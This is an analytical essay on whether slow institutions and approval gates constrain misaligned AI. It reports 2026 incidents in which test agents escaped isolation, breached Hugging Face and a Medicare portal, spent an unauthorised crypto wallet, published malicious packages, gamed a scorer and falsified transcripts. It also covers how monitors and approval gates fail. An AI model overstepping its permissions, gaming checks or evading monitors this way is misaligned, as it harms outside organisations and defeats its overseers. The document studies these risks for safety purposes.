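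Cheap AI reviewers are the obvious alternative. Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share the blind spots of the system they review and give firms false confidence. This is less of a concern if the reviewer is built very differently from that system, or if a proof checker can verify the result, as in mathematics.

Their model describes firms' incentives but does not measure how often firms act on them. The best evidence here comes from the software company that wanted to double its output. People there reviewed a shrinking share of the code without a visible loss of quality. The theory predicts this when a mistake does the firm little harm. The same incentive has much less effect in a hospital, where a regulator can stop the sale of an unproven device.

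Competition also affects how much business a company loses after a failure. In July 2025, X's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that, according to the AI Futures Project, nobody had tested. The company took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. If customers stay after a failure like that, a rival gains little by testing more carefully.

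### Why bureaucracy persists

Farrell and Shalizi think that people who expect AI to eliminate bureaucracy misunderstand what bureaucracy does. These people believe that leaders decide what they want and officials distort or delay their orders, whereas AI agents would carry out those orders quickly and exactly.

But officials spend much of their time weighing goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to divide supplies between the armed forces and civilians. An optimiser can find the best plan only after somebody has decided how much of one goal to give up for the other. That decision is political, and officials at every level make part of it by adjusting to one another.

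Officials would also adapt to AI. Chinese provincial leaders have manipulated economic figures because Beijing judged their performance by those figures. If Beijing relied on AI summaries instead, the leaders could have their staff write documents that would lead the AI to produce flattering summaries.

Farrell and Shalizi do expect AI to remove some friction. The branches of the US armed forces use so many different terms that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise them, and language models could translate between the branches. Sometimes, though, two branches use different words because they do things differently, and a smooth translation would hide this until an operation went wrong.

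Farrell and Shalizi make two arguments, which apply differently to superhuman AI. The first is that language models do well on average but badly in rare or new situations, where an experienced official might notice that something is odd. They expect this limit on ability to persist in any system descended from current technology, but an AI that far exceeded the best humans at most cognitive work would presumably have overcome much of it. The second argument, about conflicting goals, does not depend on the AI's ability. Two ministries that want different things will still want them after a brilliant adviser has explained the options, so this bottleneck would delay near-human and superhuman AI alike.

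Negotiation remains a bottleneck only while the people in charge accept that they have to negotiate. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public from those who want officials to obey the people at the top. A leader of the second kind can use AI to bypass negotiation, and a more capable system makes this easier because it can replace more of the people who might object. Replacing them removes the delay, but also the information they would have supplied. Farrell and Shalizi recall that under Mao, provincial officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones. The central government took grain based on those reports, and more than 30 million people starved.

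## AI agents that acted without permission in 2026

A leader can use AI to bypass negotiation, but a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might do so without human direction. In 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents under test had entered the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether the steps that slow lawful users would also slow a misaligned system.

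### Two routes to harm

A misaligned AI can do harm through work it has been permitted to do. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve small payments, then larger ones as it proves reliable. The AI can misdirect only the payments it controls, so if banks take 20 years to hand over most of their payments, it cannot misdirect most of them any sooner. Slow institutions limit this kind of harm and give people time to notice that something is wrong.

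An AI system can also act without permission, for instance by breaking into a computer or spending money that nobody gave it. It can do this before anyone has licensed it, trained staff or reorganised a department. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls one version of this "unintentional deployment", in which a system escapes from its test environment and gains influence although nobody decided to release it.

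| Bottleneck | Permitted deployment | Outside permission |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and other approvals | Binds | Does not bind |
| Staff training and reorganisation | Binds | Does not bind |
| Unwritten knowledge of how a firm works | Binds | Binds only if the plan needs the firm to keep running |
| Computing power | Binds | Binds |
| Money | Binds | Binds |
| Physical equipment and experiments | Binds | Binds |
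| Risk of detection | Binds | Binds |

Some of the entries in the last column are weaker than they look, because an AI system that acts without permission can try to steal computing power or money. The physical bottleneck is harder to get around.

The two routes can also combine when a firm gives an AI access for one job and the AI uses that access for something else. Slow adoption limits the number of places where this can start, but one may be enough. AI companies use their own models before anyone else does, so they provide such a place years before hospitals or courts would.

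### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

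Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they write that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the researchers had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

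According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging platform. The direct damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

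Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the test's automated scorer. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and some of those were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they warned in their messages that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

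Some agents left after writing that the attack was unethical. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. In effect, the agents had set up their own approval procedure, run by agents with the same goal.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI later set up a page for disclosing misbehaviour by its agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had usually discovered or disclosed the cases months after they happened.

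In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. In another, a model looking up public data accessed and changed an organisation's internal systems. A third model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

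The breach that attracted the most attention also happened in June. An OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

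An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian and others. OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a public government inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

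Slow institutions did nothing to prevent this breach and only delayed the response to it, much as volunteers and hospitals delay fixes for known software flaws.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company explained that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, and that misalignment began to have new kinds of real-world effects in 2026.

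### Anthropic's four intrusions

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. In each test, an outside partner gave the model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access, but by mistake it did. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations but stopped when it recognised that the organisations were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to. The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in the public repository from which most Python users install packages. Fifteen systems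 installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, at least partly. Its researchers reran the models from various points in the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the reruns.

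Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and METR is investigating the same incidents independently.

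Other developers have had similar incidents. According to Scientific American, Meta accidentally gave a model internet access during a test, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these cases involved different failures, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests.

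### Recklessness or a search for power?

Nearly all the behaviour in these accounts is consistent with agents recklessly pursuing an assigned task. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of breaches in much the same way, with people setting the objective and agents improvising ways to reach it. Training probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and that the training had rewarded it.

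The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model that gets around its restrictions to finish a task is already showing an early form of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as access and resources. On this view, a plan to gain power could grow out of an ordinary task that is hard enough, without a separate motive.

OpenAI's account contains traces of power-seeking. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found that some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, to gather information for the rest. OpenAI also reports that one agent broke into an application on another company's cloud platform, Modal, and set up access there for later attacks. But the group was still trying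 to fool a scorer, so these are better examples of how power-seeking might begin than of a plan to gain power for its own sake.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some element of both overreach and deception. The list includes only known incidents, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

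### What held the agents back

Licensing and staff training played no role in any of these events. The bottlenecks that could constrain an AI system acting without permission varied considerably in strength.

Computing power was probably the strongest bottleneck. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, says that no agents left OpenAI's network, so the models presumably kept running on the company's own computers. Such an agent stops when its developer stops running it. The Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's security staff knew about the attack. But between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which could ease the bottleneck for a system trying to keep running.

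Money was a weaker constraint. Mythos 5 looked for funds to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account, found none, and managed without the number. The OpenAI model with the cryptocurrency wallet spent someone else's money. Needing small sums hardly slowed either model, but money would be a bigger obstacle to a plan that required a data centre.

Every target in these incidents was a computer, so the incidents provide no evidence about how a misaligned system would handle a laboratory or a factory.

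The risk of detection should have constrained all of these systems, but for much of 2026 it was low.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July |

Even the quickest of these discoveries took more than a week. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. An ordinary organisational bottleneck, in which one part of a firm doesn't know what another part has seen, slowed the people who should have stopped the agents.

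To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access and had Claude review those. No group of people could have read them all, so detection also increasingly depends on AI.

### What greater ability would add

The agents acted without institutional approval even though they were not superhuman at most cognitive work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, failed at open-ended AI research in the CRUX experiments. The agents were very good at breaking into computers and found previously unknown flaws, so one might call them superhuman in that field. A system that is near-human overall but strong in security can evidently already act without permission.

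Anyone who relies on slow approval to contain misaligned AI has to explain why these agents could act without it. But if near-human systems can also skip approval, that ability alone does not make superhuman AI more dangerous than they are. A large difference in risk would have to come from what a stronger system does after skipping approval.

A stronger system might operate on a larger scale. The agents in July divided the work and built on one another's discoveries, which let them achieve things that none could have achieved alone. But most of that came from how many agents there were, and a developer can also run thousands of copies of a near-human system. Scale depends at least as much on computing power as on how capable each copy is.

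Persistence is more closely tied to capability. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, and that they rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. A system that can pursue a difficult aim for months could reach targets that are beyond a system that loses track of its aim after a day or two.

Avoiding detection may matter most, because small differences multiply over a long plan. Suppose a plan needs 50 risky steps, each with a 5% chance of alerting someone. The chance of completing all 50 unnoticed is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If a more careful system lowers the risk per step to 1%, the chance rises to 0.99^50, or about 61%, almost eight times as high. With only 10 steps, the chances would be 60% and 90%, a ratio of just 1.5. A given improvement in stealth therefore helps more as plans get longer, which is the reverse of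 compression. The calculation assumes that people catch each step independently, which is generous to the attacker if one alarm leads people to review everything.

The agents of 2026 made little use of this advantage. Anthropic's models did not hide what they did. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, but the purpose was to fool the scorer. The falsifications could also have misled a person reading the transcripts, so a system trying to deceive investigators could start from the same techniques.

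More capable models do not always behave worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement but is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. Whether a superhuman system would be more dangerous than a near-human one therefore depends on whether training improves its behaviour as fast as its abilities grow.

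### Carlsmith's conditions for catastrophe

Carlsmith's report sets out what would have to happen for misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe by 2070. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they could do with power over people. The argument has six steps, each assuming the ones before it.

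| Condition | Would slow adoption make it less likely? |
|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | Slightly, by reducing developers' revenue |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Somewhat |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | No |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | Yes for permitted deployment, hardly at all outside permission |
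| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Partly |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | No |

The answers on the right are not Carlsmith's. The fifth is the hardest to judge. A misaligned system could take control of much more if people have handed most factories, armies and power grids to AI than if those things still need people to run them. Slow adoption could therefore limit how far an escaped system gets. But many of these organisations already depend on networked computers, so refusing to adopt AI gives only partial protection.

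In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six conditions hold at about 5%, and in 2022 at more than 10%. Both figures are rough personal judgements. Every condition has to hold, so anything that makes one less likely lowers the overall probability. Late adoption helps less than it might seem if it still comes before 2070, since a twenty-year delay would leave more than twenty years for things to go wrong.

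People may also allow the most capable systems to be used sooner. Carlsmith agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody will knowingly deploy a system that is obviously useless or disobedient, but he worries about systems that are both useful and misaligned. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for whoever feeds them, but would take power if that brought them more food. People would find it hard to keep such animals in the laboratory during a pandemic, or while a rival was using them.

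In Carlsmith's scheme, the best argument for slow adoption is that it helps with correction, his term for noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. Weak systems make clumsy attempts at gaining power, which people can treat as warning shots, and people can learn more from them if very capable systems arrive later. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and took costly steps in response. It paused part of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run.

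Carlsmith gives three reasons why warnings may not be enough. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to tell only the lies that people don't catch. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so warnings may become rarer while the underlying problem stays the same. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings, for profit or because they fear a competitor. Carlsmith also writes that a laboratory can shut down an AI it notices trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but that an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove. The 2026 wallet case should have been an easy one, but OpenAI took more than two months to notice it.

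### Control without alignment

Developers can try to give an AI system the right goals (alignment) or to limit what it can do regardless of its goals (control). Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can rely mostly on control, through measures such as limited permissions, audits and monitoring. They expect developers to find many more such methods as AI spreads.

They doubt that people should rely on a model's own judgement, though they have nothing against alignment. To judge whether a request is harmful, a model would need a lot of information about the user, and providing it would break a basic rule of computer security, that each program should have only the access it needs. They compare the problem with fraudulent email. Companies filter incoming mail and warn users about malicious websites, which works whoever wrote the message, and nobody tries to build a word processor that refuses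 to write such messages.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, mediocre control helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it expects control to fail against much stronger systems, because defenders in ordinary computer security assume that they know which programs are on their side and that no attacker will devote a state's resources to targeting them. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so besides securing its computers it checks that its own staff are not working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be like the opponents such an agency faces, and that people should focus on not creating one.

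Most of what went wrong in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the developers had not applied controls they already had. Anthropic says its incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had not extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products.

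These figures probably overstate how well the controls work, because OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from its investigation, and so was testing it on behaviour it had already seen. A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring when many agents are running. If one agent in 100 would attack infrastructure, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 200 attackers without the protections and 2 with them. In July, a single agent's message was enough to start the board that 1,200 agents eventually joined.

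Two of the failures are closer to what the AI Futures Project predicts. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment that its agents escaped from, but the environment had flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It judged that no real harm was taking place because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Monitors that watched for dangerous actions and could block them caught the behaviour. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by not relying on what a model writes about itself, though a stronger system might also be better at making a harmful action look innocent.

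These cases can't settle the debate for either side, because none of the systems involved was superhuman in general. They do show that control can fail for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as a wrong setting or an unread warning, and that developers can fix many of these problems quickly once they have to. OpenAI now requires staff who receive a very severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, and it aims eventually to have fully automatic shutdowns. Half an hour is a great improvement on two months, but whether it is short enough depends on how much harm a system can do in that time and on whether its most dangerous actions have to wait for approval.

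## A simulation of approval gates, and when a delay removes a risk

An approval gate is a point where an action must wait for permission from a person or an independent mechanism, such as a second official with a physical key. Gates give people time to stop something harmful. They might also remove much of the advantage of being cleverer, because a brilliant system and an adequate one have to wait for the same approvals. Hendrik Luuk, who does computational research at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation of this idea, published in November 2026. It is the most explicit model of the compression claim, so its assumptions are worth examining closely.

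### How the simulation works

In Luuk's simulation, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and confirming one raises the agent's score. Whether a hypothesis will raise the score depends partly on what the agent has already changed. Some hypotheses become testable only after others. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity however clever he was, because it builds on centuries of later observations. The harder scenarios also include nine useless hypotheses for every real one, since most research ideas lead nowhere.

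The simulation represents intelligence as a single number, b, the chance that an agent picks the best available hypothesis on a given turn. Otherwise it picks at random. Luuk calls an agent with a b of 0.1 "regular" and one with 0.9 "superintelligent", and also includes two much weaker agents and a perfect one. For every agent, each test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones.

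In two of the six scenarios, Luuk put gates on ten hypotheses that many others depend on. Testing a gated hypothesis takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical setting. Luuk generated 100 random environments for each scenario and ran all five agents in each, for a total of 3,000 runs. The main measure is how long an agent takes to make every improvement it can find.

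### How much faster is the cleverer agent?

Let r be the share of available hypotheses that are productive, meaning that they would raise the score. With probability b the agent picks the best one, which is productive if any are. With probability 1 − b it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r, and on average it needs one divided by that many tests to make its next advance. All tests take equally long, so an agent with intelligence b₁ is faster than one with b₂ by the factor

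M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r).

For b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1, M is 1.7 if half of the hypotheses are productive and 4.8 if a tenth are. M approaches 9 as r falls to zero. If every hypothesis is productive, M is 1 and intelligence makes no difference, because any choice works.

The limit of 9 is 0.9 divided by 0.1, so it reflects Luuk's choice of agents. An agent with a b of 0.1 picks at random nine times out of ten, which poorly represents a skilled professional. If near-human AI had a b of 0.5, the limit would be 1.8, and if it had 0.01, the limit would be 90. Nobody knows what b a real system would have. The scale also ends at 1, which leaves a superhuman system little room to improve. In the simulation, the perfect agent was only 2 to 12% faster than the one with 0.9.

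### What the gates did

The table gives average times for the regular and superintelligent agents. In the first two scenarios, the agents start with 70% of the real hypotheses already confirmed. In the other four, they start with 10%.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed ratio | Lead in time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much already known, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
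| Much already known, three useless for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 84.7 |
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 79.8 |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 | 94.5 |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 | 7,774 |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 | 8,247 |

Gates cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in the digital setting and from 8.9-fold to 5.5-fold in the physical one. The smaller effect in the physical setting is weak evidence about laboratories, because Luuk made that setting's gates milder relative to the length of an ordinary test. Gates also reduced the advantage across larger gaps in intelligence. In the digital setting, the superintelligent agent was 77 times as fast as the weakest one without gates and 18 times as fast with them.

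Luuk explains that the cleverer agent weighs the likely gain of a test against the resources it requires. It runs the least demanding tests first, puts off those that need approval, and then has little left to do but wait. Gates slow it by a factor of 4.9, compared with 1.6 for the regular agent, which wastes so much time on bad ideas that a few long waits matter less.

Slow physical tests did not reduce the ratio. Each took 100 times as long as a digital test, but the cleverer agent kept its advantage of about ninefold because it needed fewer tests. Slow tests reduce the ratio only where both agents need the same number of them.

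The first two rows illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding useless hypotheses raised the ratio from 1.8 to 7.5 because it slowed the regular agent, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changed. Luuk rightly concludes that a large advantage from intelligence need not mean rapid progress. A small advantage also need not mean slow progress.

### Ratios and days

Adding the same delay to a short time and a long one always shrinks their ratio, as the fixed steps do in Amdahl's law, but leaves the difference between them unchanged. If there is a 20-minute queue at the post office, someone who lives next door has a smaller relative advantage over someone who lives farther away, but still gets home just as many minutes earlier.

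In the digital setting, the gates added about 56 units to the regular agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's, though the superintelligent agent's time grew by a larger proportion. Adding 41 units to both would have lowered the ratio of their times even further, to 2.5, so the fall to 2.8 needs no special explanation. The superintelligent agent's lead grew from 79.8 to 94.5 units. Its lead also grew in the physical setting, but by so little that the increase might be due to chance.

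The result also depends on Luuk's choice to measure the time to the last useful discovery. Luuk acknowledges that the cleverer agent's advantage would look larger at an earlier point, since it makes the productive discoveries first. Somebody who wants to do harm may need only a few discoveries. If none of those is behind a gate, an agent that leaves the gates until last could succeed before it reaches a gate.

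### Gates that always open and nobody can avoid

An agent in Luuk's model always gets through a gate if it waits long enough, so the model leaves out the protection of refusing requests. The agent also cannot go around a gate, trick the person who guards it or steal the key, whereas AI agents in 2026 broke into systems without asking anyone for approval.

Real gates often fail in a more ordinary way, when people approve dangerous requests or switch the checks off. Claude Code traditionally asked its user before running commands that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. The company had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell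 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers were also not risking their own files, so people may be more careful with real projects. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Most often the user had told the agent to stop asking. In other cases the approval request was uninformative, for example because it named a script but not what the script would do.

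Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help either. In one condition of an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task. Only 15 ran automatically under the users' rules, and users approved the other 133 when asked.

A gate of this kind takes a few seconds and refuses almost nothing, so it neither delays nor prevents a harmful action. Unlike Luuk's gates, the automated check adds almost no delay and protects only by refusing. People do look harder at some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that a few gates on important decisions work better than hundreds on minor ones.

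### The list of hypotheses

Luuk's agents can only choose from a list that the simulation gives them. They all end with about the same score after confirming roughly 9 to 12 hypotheses, and the cleverer ones just reach it sooner. Like Amdahl's law, the simulation therefore leaves out results that a near-human system would never reach. It also can't represent a system that finds a way to do without the gated step.

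Luuk replies to part of this by arguing that a new way of running experiments is itself a hypothesis that somebody has to test, so inventing it takes time too. But it could then make later tests much faster, and Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out. The simulation also leaves out competition between developers, knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and inventions that combine earlier results. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems.

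The paper's other formula builds in compression from the start. It expresses an agent's practical effect as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent can carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. Without control, an agent has no effect, however intelligent it is. But dividing the whole sum by its value at zero intelligence gives 1 + IK/(K + 1), which is never more than 1.5. Perfect intelligence can therefore add at most half to what an agent with none achieves. Luuk offers the formula as a way to keep track of different routes to harm and not as a quantitative law, so it can't serve as evidence that intelligence matters little.

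Luuk makes an exception for purely digital settings. There, an agent can run its experiments at computer speed, and gates fail if it can get around them and act before anyone mounts a defence. Luuk's examples are financial transfers at machine speed and the use of stolen credentials to reconfigure cloud servers. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring several people or a physical key for the most dangerous actions, but expects commercial pressure to erode such gates because they cause delay. Luuk writes that if every complex system contained a flaw that led to its most important controls, controls would ultimately be futile and only alignment would remain. Luuk does not think that superintelligence implies this, since an agent would still have to find the flaw and exploit it before people reacted.

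Luuk's title recommends controlling what AI can do and know over limiting its intelligence. The simulation gives this mixed support. In the digital setting, gates raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5 units, while using the regular agent without gates would have raised it to 90.3. In the physical setting, gates raised the time from 979 to 1,846, while using the regular agent without gates would have raised it to 8,753. The gates would have to be about twice as long in the digital setting and nine times as long in the physical one to match the effect of lower intelligence.

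Luuk's objections to limiting intelligence are mostly about whether anyone could do it. If an AI improves itself very quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, approval gates also have time to work. A limited system is less useful, and another developer may build an unlimited one. Even if these objections are right, the difference in intelligence could still be harmful.

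### A smaller ratio with the same risk

A harmful plan succeeds if it finishes within the response time, which is how long people need to notice the plan and stop it. The simulation has no such deadline. As an invented example, suppose a weaker system needs 100 days to do serious harm and a stronger one needs 12. If people notice either attempt at once and need 60 days to stop it, they stop the weaker system in time but not the stronger one.

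| Length of gate | Weaker system needs | Stronger system needs | Ratio | Who succeeds if people need 60 days | Who succeeds if people need 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 days | 12 days | 8.3 | Only the stronger | Only the stronger |
| 30 days | 130 | 42 | 3.1 | Only the stronger | Only the stronger |
| 60 days | 160 | 72 | 2.2 | Neither | Only the stronger |

The 30-day gate removes most of the stronger system's relative advantage, about as much as the gates in Luuk's digital setting did, but prevents nothing. The 60-day gate stops both systems. The ratio doesn't show at what length a gate begins to stop the stronger system. Lengthening the gate from 47 to 49 days lowers the ratio only from 2.5 to 2.4, but the stronger system goes from succeeding with a day to spare to failing. To stop it, the gate has to be at least as long as the response time minus the time the system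 needs, which is 48 days here, or 78 days if institutions take 90 days to respond.

Ninety days is a plausible figure. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, partly because it wanted to finish its investigation first.

In practice, nobody knows the response time in advance. Suppose people have the same chance of stopping the attempt each day and take 60 days on average. A system that needs T days then succeeds with probability e^(−T/60). Without a gate, the weaker system has a 19% chance of success and the stronger one has an 82% chance. A 30-day gate lowers these figures to 11% and 50%, and a 60-day gate lowers them to 7% and 30%. Both gates reduce the risk, although neither is certain to stop an attempt, and the 60-day gate narrows the gap from 63 percentage points to 23. But the stronger system remains 4.3 times as likely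 to succeed in all three cases, because it is still 88 days faster. Relative risk in this version depends on that lead in days, which the gates do not change, rather than on the ratio of the two times, which falls from 8.3 to 2.2 with the 60-day gate.

### When slowness makes the systems equally dangerous

Slow institutions lengthen both approval delays and response times. An agency that takes months to grant a permit may also take months to investigate an alarm. If a country has a 30-day gate and a 60-day response time, and all its institutions become faster or slower by the same factor, the gate will still be half as long as the response time.

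| Speed of institutions | Gate | Response time | Weaker system needs | Stronger system needs | Who succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 10 days | 20 days | 110 days | 22 days | Neither |
| As before | 30 | 60 | 130 | 42 | Only the stronger |
| Four times as slow | 120 | 240 | 220 | 132 | Both |

Very slow institutions erase the difference in risk here because they let the weaker system succeed as well. Anyone who concludes from slow institutions that superhuman AI would be hardly more dangerous than near-human AI has to rule out this possibility. In the table, the two systems differ in risk only if institutions are quick enough to stop the weaker system but too slow to stop the stronger one.

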